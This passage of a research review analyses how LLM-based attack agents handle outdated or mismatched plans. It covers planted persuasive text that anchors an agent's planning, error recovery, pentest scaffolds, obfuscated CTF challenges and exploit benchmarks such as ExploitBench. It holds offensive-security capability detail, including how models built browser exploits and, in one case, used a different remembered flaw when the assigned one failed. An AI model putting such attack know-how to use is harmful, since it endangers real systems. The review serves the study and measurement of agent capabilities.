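An agent that starts from a write-up has a plan before it has seen the target. In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that if a wrong initial direction survives the first round of feedback, later rounds seldom correct it. They call this *initialization anchoring*.

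In each of the researchers' 112 tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.1 reviewed outside material, such as a loan application or a product description, rather than carrying out an attack. The material contained text that the researchers had planted to favour one conclusion, and the agent's tools could return facts that contradicted that text. In each round the agent acted, received feedback and revised its plan. The researchers tried four kinds of feedback, from plain tool results to self-criticism and independently retrieved information.

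The first round corrected 46% of the biased plans, the second corrected 13% of those remaining, and the third corrected 7% of those still left. This leaves about 44% of the biased plans uncorrected, consistent with the 43.5% of cases in which the bias determined the final decision.

Falling rates could mean that the first round fixes the easy cases. To check, the researchers forced the bias to survive one round and then let the agent continue normally. This raised the share of biased decisions by 29.9 percentage points when done in the first round, 9.0 in the second and 3.8 in the third. The first-round result implies that later rounds corrected only about 27% of the plans forced past the first, even though these included all the easy cases.

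They also planted the same text at different times, keeping the number of remaining feedback rounds the same. The bias determined the outcome in 43.5% of cases when the text was planted before planning began, and in 29.9% when it was planted after the third round.

Further experiments varied what the agent had in its context:

| What the researchers varied | Condition | Decisions that followed the bias |
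|---|---|---|
| History | Full record of earlier rounds | 43.5% |
| | Only the latest round | 30.7% |
| | Full record, with support for the bias made neutral | 27.2% |
| First plan | Opposed to the bias | 6.0% |
| | Neutral | 17.3% |
| | Mildly biased | 45.1% |
| | Strongly biased | 37.4% |
| Contrary evidence | None | 58.8% |
| | Whatever the agent found itself | 43.5% |
| | Everything available | 18.3% |

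A mildly biased plan lasted longer than a strongly biased one, probably because it conflicted less obviously with the task. A write-up for almost the right version of a program might similarly mislead an agent for longer than one for an obviously different product. Zang and colleagues did not test this, and their planted text was designed to persuade, unlike a write-up. An attacking agent may also get clearer feedback, since a refused command is stronger evidence against a plan than a doubtful fact about a loan applicant, although a command that fails silently provides no such evidence.

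Deleting old rounds from an agent's history makes it less likely to persist with its first plan, but an attacking agent needs the passwords and addresses it found in those rounds, and context forgetting was the largest planning failure in the 200 attack traces. In Zang and colleagues' tests, keeping the facts but removing the old arguments for the plan worked better than deleting the rounds.

### Recovering from errors without help

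Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents corrected their own errors. They collected 1,259 traces of agents browsing the web, editing documents and working across desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as recovered once the agent had resolved it, even if the agent later failed the task. Recovery in an attack is a stricter standard because the agent must reach its goal. Many of the errors were also the agent's own slips, such as typing into the wrong field, rather than the result of a faulty description of the target.

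The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%). They recovered more often on desktop tasks (55%) than on web tasks (33%), but different models performed the two sets. Recovery took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though a few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps. Stopping an agent after a handful of failed steps would therefore allow most recoveries but prevent some late ones.

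Agents usually noticed an error faster than they fixed it. When the trace showed the moment of recognition, it typically came about one step after the error, while the time taken to correct the error varied much more. In 172 cases the agent recovered with no visible sign that it had noticed the error, so an assessor who looks only for explicit admissions will miss some recoveries.

Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what worked before. But the same-type group contains only types of error that the agent had already fixed, so its recovery rate would probably be higher even if the agent had learned nothing.

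Recovering from only some errors brought little benefit. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Similarly, when an attack plan has several mismatches with the target, correcting only some of them may help little.

The researchers also trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It was right in 74% to 77% of desktop cases, depending on the agent's model, compared with 56% to 67% for always predicting recovery. So when an error occurs, there is some evidence about whether to carry on, but not enough to decide reliably.

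### Remedies and their measured effects

Three studies tested ways to improve an attacking agent's decisions. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) added modules to three systems from 2023 and 2024. An adaptive-planning module let an agent reorder its subgoals and change route after a partial failure, and another module monitored the network for changes.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* presents CheckMate, a system that keeps the plan outside the language model. A classical planner lists the possible actions, and the model chooses one.

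In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used 30 web challenges without public solutions. They added an evaluator, a second model that judges each proposed action and can send it back with criticism. In a further version, a planner first explored the target and gave both models a written plan.

| Remedy | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive planning (Huang and colleagues) | Three systems without the module | Subtasks completed: up 27.1, 11.0 and 20.3 points |
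| Real-time monitoring (Huang and colleagues) | The same three systems | Subtasks completed: up 5.0 points in each |
| External classical planner (CheckMate) | Claude Code with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Success rate up by over 20%; 100% of tasks solved in all three runs, against 75% |
| Evaluator (Bouchari and colleagues) | A single GPT-5 agent | 19 of 30 solved at least once by both; 14 solved in all three runs, against 12 |
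| Planner and evaluator (Bouchari and colleagues) | A single GPT-5 agent | 19 of 30 solved at least once by both; 16 solved in all three runs, against 12 |

The gains that Huang and colleagues report for adaptive planning appear not to have been measured separately. The study tested five modules on three systems, and for each system the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. For AutoAttacker, the sum is 25.9 + 12.3 + 15.6 + 14.1 + 27.1 + 5.0. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this total three times. The researchers seem to have divided the failed subtasks among the modules, in which case the figures don't show what adding one module would achieve.

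Their explanation of why agents got stuck in loops is more useful. They attributed 68% of cases to prompts that had no stopping condition, 22% to missing shared memory between an agent's components, and 10% to the model's tendency to repeat safe steps. Much of the persistence in these older systems therefore came from the scaffold.

CheckMate's advantage is easier to interpret because both agents used the same model. On 20 tasks that both could solve, it also cost 53% less and took 54% less time. However, it had both a planner and ready-made actions for specialised security tools. To separate their effects, the researchers gave one version of an agent a searchable database of those tools and another version a structured planning file. CheckMate remained the cheapest, fastest and most consistent.

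In that study, Claude Code often struggled because it gave up on an approach too soon. On one server, its first scans failed because it lacked administrator rights. Repeating them with those rights would have worked, but the agent wrote its own scanning scripts instead. Later it spent a long time setting up one attack tool, then left it to look at another. It needed 26 steps, compared with three for CheckMate.

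Bouchari and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their single agent. In one run, it confirmed at step 9 that a shop would show it other people's orders. It then made six unrelated guesses before returning to the weakness, and found the flag at step 22. In another run, it had found a way past a filter by step 31 but never used it, and spent much of the remaining run searching image files for the flag.

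The evaluator alone gave limited help because it judged each action without seeing the whole run. On tasks the agent failed to solve, the two models tended to repeat a cycle of rejection and revision. When the evaluator had a plan to refer to, its objections became more constructive. The average number of steps fell from 32 to 24, and failed runs ended after about 40 steps on average, below the limit of 50. However, the average run time nearly tripled, from 337 to 926 seconds.

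None of this increased the number of challenges the agent could solve at least once. A plan makes an agent more consistent, but it doesn't help much when the plan is wrong. The planner identified the right weakness in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agent solved 19 of those. No version of the agent recognised the weakness in the other seven, and neither did Claude Code with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

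### Whether stronger models outgrow the problem

Deng and colleagues conclude that larger models alone do not remove planning failures. Their best evidence comes from GOAD, where the older attack systems using GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 took over at most two of the five computers, while PentestGPT v2 took over four with the same models. A better scaffold clearly helped models of that generation.

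But this doesn't show that planning failures are independent of the model, because the researchers report how the failures varied with task length but not between models. Some of their other results suggest that model strength matters a lot. The five older systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode solved 54% with little more than a command line, about as many as the older systems did with the same model and all their planning aids. Deng and colleagues explain that those aids mostly made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Their own difficulty estimates may become unnecessary for the same reason.

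The other studies also found large differences between models. Bouchari and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in their simplest design raised the number of solved challenges from 9 to 19. Adding a planner and an evaluator to the GPT-5 version left the number at 19. On desktop tasks where every model made errors, Duan and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%.

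Outside security, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) studies how people and AI agents play ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they played and compared the recordings with the published reasoning of AI agents. They counted how often players corrected a wrong rule they had accepted, and how often they recovered after a failed attempt.

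| Successful runs | Wrong beliefs corrected | Failed attempts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents (119 runs) | 451 of 593 (76%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| People (144 runs) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 916 of 1,002 (91%) |

The agents recovered about as often as people did. The comparison of beliefs is weak, because people voiced only 15 wrong conclusions, while the agents wrote many of theirs down in notes and code. A more serious limitation is that the counts cover only successful runs, so they leave out any agent that held on to a wrong rule until it lost the game. All 119 AI runs also used scaffolds that helped the model with memory, planning or testing its ideas, so the result is weak evidence of what the models would do alone.

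In the games they won, the agents never visibly corrected 142 of their wrong beliefs. An attacking agent could likewise succeed while misunderstanding part of its target, so an assessor can't infer from a success that the agent worked out every mismatch between the target and its description.

These results weaken the claim that planning failures persist regardless of the model, but they don't show that the failures disappear. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues judged that the models of the time could not carry out attacks requiring real invention. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had repeatedly compromised Zero Energy without a prepared route, so they must have abandoned dead ends before their budget ran out.

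## Changed addresses, names and code layout

Changed identifiers and rewritten code that behaves the same are the mildest mismatches because the attack strategy still works. An agent that understands its plan only has to replace the old details with the new ones.

### One network, six sets of addresses

Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, tested this kind of change on its own in NetSecGame, a simulator of attacks on a small company network. The network has five office computers and five servers, with a firewall between the two groups. The agent starts on a random office computer and has 100 steps to find the server that holds certain data, take control of it and send the data to a machine on the internet. At each step it scans a network, looks for services on a machine, exploits a service, looks for data or copies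 data out, and it has to give the addresses involved.

The researchers made six versions of the network that differed only in their addresses. The learning agents trained on five versions and were tested on the sixth.

| Agent | How it chooses an action | Games won on the sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any valid action | 6% |
| DDQN | Learned values, from a description that includes addresses | 0% |
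| DQN (two types) | Learned values, from 12 features that leave out addresses | 2% and 3% |
| Reptile | The same 12 features, plus practice on the sixth version | 3% |
| MAML | The same 12 features, plus practice on the sixth version | 40% |
| Concept-based | Learned values, with each address replaced by a description of the machine | 66% |
| LLM-BERT | A language model analyses the situation and smaller trained models pick the action | 52% |
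| ReAct | A language model picks every action, with no training on the game | 95% |

The first six agents in the table don't use a language model to make decisions. All except the random agent learn by *reinforcement learning*, which means they play many games and use the rewards they receive to adjust their *policy*, the rule that selects an action in each situation.

DDQN shows most clearly how a policy can depend on addresses. It converts a text description of the situation into a list of numbers, then uses those numbers to estimate the value of every possible action. Descriptions of one network under four address ranges produced lists that formed four separate clusters. DDQN therefore handled a familiar situation with new addresses as an unfamiliar one and could not apply what it had learned. The paper reports DDQN's win rate on familiar networks as 100% in one place and zero in another,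 so the size of the drop when addresses change is uncertain.

DQN's failure is harder to explain by the changed addresses. Its features include the number of services on a machine and the share of known machines that the agent controls. If only the addresses change, these features should be the same on the sixth version as on the first five. Yet the two types of DQN won 2% and 3% of games on the sixth version, compared with 25% and 35% when they trained and played on a single version.

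One possible explanation is that DQN made occasional random moves in training but always chose its top-rated move in the test. At the end of training on the five versions, it won more than a third of its games. Random moves can free a stuck agent, and without them a mediocre policy may stay stuck until time runs out.

### Abstract descriptions and practice

The concept-based agent replaces each address with a label for what it knows about the machine, such as "an internal machine under my control that offers remote login". It learns which actions work between machines with which labels, and converts the labels back to real addresses when it acts. New addresses therefore don't affect what it has learned.

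The drawback of abstraction is that several machines can fit one label, and the agent then usually picks one at random. Its wins took 50 steps on average, compared with 28 for ReAct, and it needed 331,000 training games. It also had handwritten rules that stopped it from repeating an action or attacking a machine it already controlled, so abstraction may not account for all of its 66%.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) instead trains a policy that can adapt quickly. The agent played 150 practice games on the sixth version, updating its policy three times, and then won 40% of 350 scored games. Reptile, a method based on the same idea that needs less computation, also practised on the sixth version but won only 3%, so practice alone doesn't guarantee adaptation. Real attackers seldom get 150 practice runs on a victim's network.

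Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tested abstraction under a larger change, a switch of simulator. They trained agents in CyberWheel and ran them in other simulators without further training. An agent that carried its old inputs and actions over to NetSecGame won 13.5% of games. The researchers then hand-built a shared description that records how far the attack on each machine has progressed. An agent with this description won 47.4% of games in NetSecGame, compared with 99.1% in CyberWheel.

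Saika and colleagues also trained a program to make data from the two simulators look alike. With this addition, the agent won 45.2% of games in NetSecGame and 60.5% in CyberWheel. The gap between simulators shrank only because the agent got worse in CyberWheel, though they count the smaller gap as an improvement. The program did help in CyberBattleSim, which differs from CyberWheel more than NetSecGame does. There, the agent with only the handmade description captured no machines in 20 games, while the agent with the added program won all 20.

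### Why the language model did best, and how it lost

The ReAct agent in NetSecGame used gpt-oss-120b, the open OpenAI model from the planted-solution tests. At each step it received the rules, a text description of the current situation, and its last ten actions with their results. This text included the current addresses, so the model only had to copy the right one into its next action. The general order of an attack, with scanning before exploiting, does not depend on the addresses.

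ReAct won 250 of 263 games. In 12 of the 13 losses, it reached the limit on invalid actions. It repeated more actions in the games it lost than in those it won, and the lost games lasted 97 steps on average. The agent could see only its last ten actions, so it may have retried actions that had failed earlier.

LLM-BERT had a worse problem with repetition, but new addresses hardly affected its success rate. It won 52.2% of games on a familiar version and 51.6% on the sixth version. Its smaller models had been trained on records of ReAct's play and, like ReAct, filled in addresses from the text they were given.

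Addresses may still have influenced ReAct slightly. Its win rate varied substantially across the other five versions, which differed only in their addresses. Lukáš and colleagues suggest that new addresses can change the order in which the prompt lists the available actions, and that this order affects which actions the model attends to.

The agents had different advantages. The language models had learned about computer networks before the experiment, MAML and Reptile could practise on the test network, the concept-based agent had handwritten rules, and DDQN received a full list of possible actions at the start. ReAct also used far more computation per decision than the others. The ranking therefore compares complete designs, and it is based on a single unseen set of addresses.

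ReAct also had no old addresses to discard, because it had not trained on the other versions or received a write-up of them. Its 95% shows that a language model can attack a network using only the addresses it finds there. An agent with an outdated plan must also recognise which details are wrong, which this experiment did not test.

### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 Python CTF challenges and turned each into a *challenge family*, a set of programs that look different but do the same thing, so the same solution works for all of them. In one challenge, Dynastic, the agent receives an encrypted message and the program that encrypted it, and has to reverse the encryption.

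The researchers' tool, Evolve-CTF, makes three kinds of change:

- *Renaming* replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with unrelated programming terms or random strings in various languages.
- *Insertion* adds loops, conditionals, functions or comments that don't affect the result. An inserted conditional might contain code that never runs because its test is always false, although this is hard to see. A fifth option combines all four, with fewer of each so that the program doesn't become much longer than with one kind alone.
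- *Obfuscation* uses a separate program, PyObfuscator, to rename everything, encrypt the text strings and compress the code. The result is unreadable until someone unpacks it.

A family has 24 members, called *instances*, because each of the six choices for insertion (none or one of the five options) can come with or without renaming and with or without obfuscation.

Evolve-CTF runs the challenge's reference solution on every instance to confirm that it still works. Otherwise, an agent might fail only because a change had made the challenge impossible. The researchers excluded challenges whose reference solution was missing or faulty, and kept only those that models from 2025 could already solve reliably, so the high score on the original versions results from this selection.

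The study tested nine models from 2025, four of them at two reasoning settings, for 13 configurations. Each configuration tried every instance five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. The table shows the share of runs that found the flag.

| Change to the code | Original names | Renamed first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 97% |
| Comments inserted | 97% | 96% |
| Conditionals inserted | 95% | 91% |
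| Functions inserted | 94% | 89% |
| Loops inserted | 89% | 81% |
| All four inserted | 64% | 56% |
| Obfuscation | 28% | 27% |

Renaming alone made almost no difference, but it caused a drop of seven or eight points when the code also contained extra loops or all four insertions. The original names probably helped agents pick out the real code among the additions.

The four insertions together also lowered the success rate more than their separate effects would suggest. Multiplying those effects, with each insertion at full strength, gives an expected success rate of about 82%. The measured rate was 64%, even though the combined test used fewer insertions of each kind.

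The averages include three challenges that the agent can solve just by running the program it receives. Agents solved these nearly every time, however unreadable the code was. Assuming they always did, their success rate on the other 13 challenges was about 56% with all four insertions and about 12% with obfuscation.

### What the lower scores mean

Failure on altered code does not prove that an agent had memorised the original. *AttackonCTF* (2026) uses reasoning similar to the memorisation argument in a study of models that look for flaws in hardware designs. The models detected between 75% and 83% of the planted flaws when they had access to the original design or similar code. The paper argues that if they were really reasoning about security, they should do about as well without the original. But comparing two versions is also a sensible way for a human analyst to find a flaw, and losing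 access to one of them makes the job harder.

Obfuscation removes familiar cues and also adds work. In the Evolve-CTF experiment, agents ran command-line tools 4,440 times on the original challenges, 4,535 times on the renamed ones and 8,776 times on those with all four insertions. Much of the increase came from searching long files for relevant words and reading the lines around them.

Of the failures, 97.9% occurred because the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and only 1.1% because it submitted three wrong flags. This suggests that most of the failed agents were still working when they reached the limit, although some might never have succeeded even with more tokens.

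Two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at the same obfuscated challenge show how much can depend on a small error. Both times, the model quickly recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. In the first attempt, the script worked and the rest was fairly easy. In the second, the script had a syntax error, and the model tried several other approaches before correcting it. By then it had too little of its budget left to finish.

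The low scores under obfuscation are evidence that the agents hadn't memorised the flags. None of the changes to the code affect what the program does, so all the instances in a family have the same flag, and an agent that remembered it could submit it without reading the code. A high score on renamed code doesn't rule out memorisation, since a remembered flag would still be correct.

People also do worse on obfuscated code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study who predicted the output of short programs. The students' accuracy fell from 40.5% on the original programs to 31.1% when the programs had new names and a scrambled order of execution. Few of the students can have memorised the originals, so the extra difficulty explains most or all of their drop.

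Le and colleagues also tested meaningless and misleading names separately. The two strongest models, both small by current standards, did about as well with meaningless names as with the originals, but their accuracy fell by 11 and 12 points with misleading ones. The students lost only about two points with either kind. An agent that relies on an outdated write-up tends to get wrong names rather than meaningless ones, so the renaming result from Evolve-CTF may understate the problem it faces.

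Models don't seem to need the original names to understand code. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to restore names in obfuscated programs in another language, Java. Even with the most helpful surrounding code, the models recovered the exact original name no more than 16.4% of the time. Some of their wrong answers were reasonable, such as "getResource" for "getURL". The agents in the Evolve-CTF tests probably coped with renaming similarly, by inferring what each part was for.

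Records of agents' attempts provide more direct evidence about memorisation than scores do. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges. These challenges included the two collections that Evolve-CTF's challenges came from. Of 1,056 recovered flags, 127 first appeared in the agent's reasoning rather than in a command's output. Human reviewers concluded that the agent had worked out 115 of these and remembered 9.

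Agents recalled the flag outright in under 1% of recoveries. But depending on the collection, 13% to 38% of recovered flags had no demonstrated exploit behind them, often because the flag was visible without one. An agent could also remember how a challenge works and then carry out the attack properly, which would leave a record much like that of an agent that had discovered the method itself.

The Evolve-CTF scores are best understood as a measure of how well agents could work through clutter within a limit of 200,000 tokens. Unlike in the tests of noticing, more reasoning made little difference, but the choice of model mattered. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall and was noticeably better than the others on code with all four insertions. The token limit is tight for an agent that has to unpack and search a program, and Honarvar and colleagues did not test a larger one. By comparison, the models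 that compromised Zero Energy in late 2026 worked for many hours per run.

### Random ports, file paths and flags

An earlier experiment appears to show that surface changes help agents. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 658 challenges built to produce training examples for security agents. Each challenge runs in a *container*, an isolated software environment that a program can quickly rebuild. In one condition, the container stayed the same for every attempt. In the other, the researchers randomly changed port numbers (which identify services on a machine) and file paths, added irrelevant code, and generated new flags where the challenge allowed it.

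Zhuo and colleagues gave two models up to four attempts at each challenge and counted the challenges that each model solved at least once. With random changes, the count rose from 169 to 211 for Qwen3-Coder and from 156 to 217 for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers conclude that the variation prevents agents from overfitting to details of their environment and encourages more robust strategies.

But neither model learned between attempts, so the experiment could not have made their strategies more robust. Varied attempts also tend to raise the number of challenges solved at least once. A detail of the container that misleads the agent will probably do so in all four attempts if the container stays the same, but with random changes a later attempt may avoid the problem.

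Suppose that 30% of containers have a detail that always makes the agent fail, and that the agent solves the others 30% of the time. Its chance of success in a single attempt is 21%. Over four attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 53% if the container stays the same and 61% if each attempt uses a new one, even though the agent's skill is identical.

The researchers mention a similar benefit, since a rebuilt container may avoid a setup error that blocked earlier attempts. Such errors probably explain only part of the gain, because 98% of the containers passed automatic checks. Variety doesn't explain all of it either, because the models solved somewhat more challenges with random changes even when they had only one attempt, although the gap widened with more attempts. A measure of robustness would instead compare an agent's success on the original and changed versions of each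 challenge. A count of flags also can't show whether an agent took a different route in the changed container.

Another experiment in the CTF-Dojo study comes closer to testing an agent with an outdated plan. The researchers found write-ups for 150 of the challenges, removed the flags and gave the text to six models as a hint. The average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217, and every model improved. The write-ups described the challenges as they ran in the original competitions, so any server addresses and ports they mentioned were probably wrong for the rebuilt containers. The strategy in the write-ups evidently helped the models more than the outdated details hurt them. The study didn't test corrected write-ups, so it doesn't show how many more challenges the models would have solved with the right details.

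## Known vulnerabilities in unfamiliar versions and configurations

Different addresses and names don't change the logic of an attack, but a different version or configuration can break it. Even when an agent has identified which flaw to exploit, it may have to rebuild the attack for the specific target.

### Why a published attack fails on another build

Researchers who report a flaw often publish a *proof of concept*, a short program or input that demonstrates it. Anthropic points out that a proof of concept shows only that the flaw is reachable, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Many only crash the program. An *exploit* gives the attacker something useful, such as control of the program.

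Both are written for a particular *build*, the program produced by compiling one version of the source code with one set of options. The two obstacles in the web-shop example are a vendor's fix and a disabled feature. Another build may also have settings that keep an attacker's input from reaching the flaw.

An exploit may fail even when the attacker can reach the flaw, because many exploits depend on where a program keeps things in memory. Compiling the same source code with different options can change those locations while leaving the flaw in place. Newer builds may also have protections that stop the program as soon as they detect damage to its memory.

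### Remembering an answer or a technique

An agent whose training data described a flaw may recall an *answer*, such as the exact input or memory address that worked on the original machine, or a *technique*, a general method for exploiting that type of flaw. If the target differs in a detail the answer depends on, the answer fails, but the technique can still work because the agent works out the details by examining the target.

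A test of adaptation should give credit for recalled techniques but not for recalled answers. Human exploit developers routinely reuse techniques they remember, and an agent that does this well endangers systems that nobody has written about.

### How ExploitBench withholds credit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a test that works roughly this way, covering 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs code on web pages. These are hard targets, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw.

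The agent receives the source code of the vulnerable version, a short description of the flaw and the vendor's fix, but no proof of concept. It can freely rebuild and debug the program within a 300-turn limit. A separate grading program runs the agent's submissions on unmodified copies of V8 and checks for 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers.

The table shows the number of flaws on which three models reached each tier in at least one of three attempts, as of May 2026. The *sandbox* is a closed-off area of memory meant to contain the damage from a flaw.

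| What the agent has to demonstrate | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its input reaches the code that the vendor fixed | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Its input triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 |
| It gains some control over memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| It can locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| It controls which instructions the program runs | 18 | 1 | 0 |

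Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not public at the time, achieved *arbitrary code execution* on 18 flaws, meaning it could make the program run code of its choice. None of the eight public models did so on any flaw in the main comparison. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, instead of the standard one.

To stop agents from getting credit for remembered values, the grading program sets a new challenge for each of the higher capabilities. For example, an exploit that is supposed to read memory must return a random number that the grader has just hidden there. The grader runs each submission three times, with a different memory layout and new random values each time, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. An address that the agent copied from a write-up or observed in its own earlier tests will fail.

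This rule also penalises unreliable exploits. One that works 70% of the time passes all three runs only about 34% of the time, although the agent can keep resubmitting until it runs out of turns.

Lee and Brumley also audited the records of 615 finished attempts. The audit flagged 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses. None of these had earned credit in the randomised runs, so the audit only helped the researchers understand what had happened.

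Lee and Brumley describe the addresses in the 429 submissions as leaked or guessed. Their standard example is an obvious placeholder with the digits 1 to 8 in order, so not all of the submissions are cases of recall. An agent that had copied an address from a published exploit would have been caught the same way, but the count doesn't show how often this happened.

The researchers observed agents recalling techniques. The agents that reliably gained control over memory did so by reading the vendor's fix, identifying which assumption the flaw violated, and using familiar methods to build an exploit around it. Lee and Brumley don't say how many such cases they saw, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

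ExploitBench also creates only a small mismatch. The memory layout changes between runs, but the agent has a copy of the exact version that the grader will use. Lee and Brumley deliberately did not test whether an exploit still works when the attacker is unsure of the target's version. A high score therefore shows that an agent can fit a technique to a build it can study, but not that it can cope with a wrong description of the build.

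### A perfect score and an unassigned flaw

By September, the strongest model had solved the whole benchmark. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI calculates this score differently from the counts in the table. For each flaw, the score is the share of the 16 capabilities that the model demonstrated across five attempts, or 100% if any attempt achieved code execution. An overall score of 100% therefore means that GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution at least once on all 41 flaws. It did so even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. No later model can score higher, so ExploitBench can no longer separate the strongest models.

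OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model received the description and fix for a 2023 flaw but failed to produce a working exploit. The model then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to execute code.

The randomised runs could not have prevented this, because the exploit was real and the higher tiers test what an exploit can do, not which flaw it uses. Lee and Brumley had argued that their grading needs no separate check that the agent used the intended flaw, but this case shows that one is needed, at least if the aim is to measure skill with a particular flaw.

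It is also a clear example of recovery by switching to another route. Either flaw would serve an attacker facing an old browser. But this recovery depended on the model remembering a second flaw, and on the target being old enough to contain several that are now public. It would not have been possible against a target with only one unfixed flaw.

### Flaws disclosed after training

An agent cannot have memorised how to exploit a flaw that became public after its training data ends. OpenAI built a second test because of concerns about contamination, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws from 13 Chrome releases, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. The agent must achieve code execution by exploiting the flaw it is given.

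| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 older flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| OpenAI's second test (20 recent flaws) | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The 5.5% success rate understates what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. OpenAI attributes the low rate to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that the model reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Using that figure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded a little over three times as often as its predecessor, rather than seven times.

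The 100% and 39% scores measure different things, so the drop between them may not be due to contamination. The older score pools five attempts and includes partial credit. The newer one seems to be the share of attempts that succeeded, because 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number. All three reported scores would fit 200 attempts, with 78, 11 and 23 successes.

If 39% is the average chance of success per attempt, five attempts at each flaw could produce at least one success on 39% to 92% of the flaws. The figure would be 39% if the model always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, and 92% if it had the same chance on every flaw. OpenAI notes that some of the recent flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%.

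Scores can also be low on flaws that had been public for longer. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% on ExploitGym, a benchmark from about the same time as ExploitBench that also covers the Linux kernel and other programs. So a score of 39% is not enough to conclude that the model struggles with unfamiliar flaws.

The second test is still good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can build exploits for flaws it has never read about, and that it does so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't show how much the model relied on remembered techniques, since a new flaw in V8 may resemble many old ones. Not every success can be credited to the assigned flaw alone, because the model also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits.

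Twenty flaws in one browser engine are also weak evidence about other software. The flaws will stop being new once a later model's training data includes them, so the test will be useful only for a short time.

### Whether a written description helps

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better with an advisory than without one, using 100 known flaws in 53 open-source projects. The agents received two compiled versions of each program, one with the flaw and one from after the fix, but no source code. They had to work out what had changed, then use that knowledge to attack a service running the old version.

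The researchers scored two outcomes separately. An agent *recovered the vulnerability* if it found an input that triggered the flaw in the old version but caused no failure in the new one. It *exploited* the service if it used that flaw or another to retrieve a hidden flag from the service. People checked the records to reject flags that the agent had obtained by other means.

| Agent | Recovered the vulnerability | Exploited the service |
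|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

In these main runs, no agent had a description of the flaw. The researchers then gave two of the agents descriptions for 50 of the tasks and compared the results with those for the same tasks without descriptions.

| Agent | Outcome | Without description | With description |
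|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Recovered | 45 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Codex | Exploited | 12 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Kimi | Recovered | 32 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Kimi | Exploited | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Kimi did slightly better with descriptions and Codex slightly worse, but these differences are too small to show that descriptions help or hurt either agent. Each agent tried the same tasks with and without descriptions, so only the tasks whose outcome changed provide evidence. The evidence that descriptions help Kimi would be strongest if it recovered three more vulnerabilities with them and missed none that it recovered without them. But even if descriptions had no effect, three changed outcomes would all go the same way one time in four.

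With six changed outcomes, all in the same direction, that chance falls to about 3%. A matched sample of 50 can therefore detect an effect of around 12 percentage points if no task changes in the other direction, but it will usually miss smaller effects. For Kimi's recovery rate, a rough 95% range that ignores the matching runs from 12 points worse to 24 points better, so descriptions could be fairly harmful, useless or very helpful.

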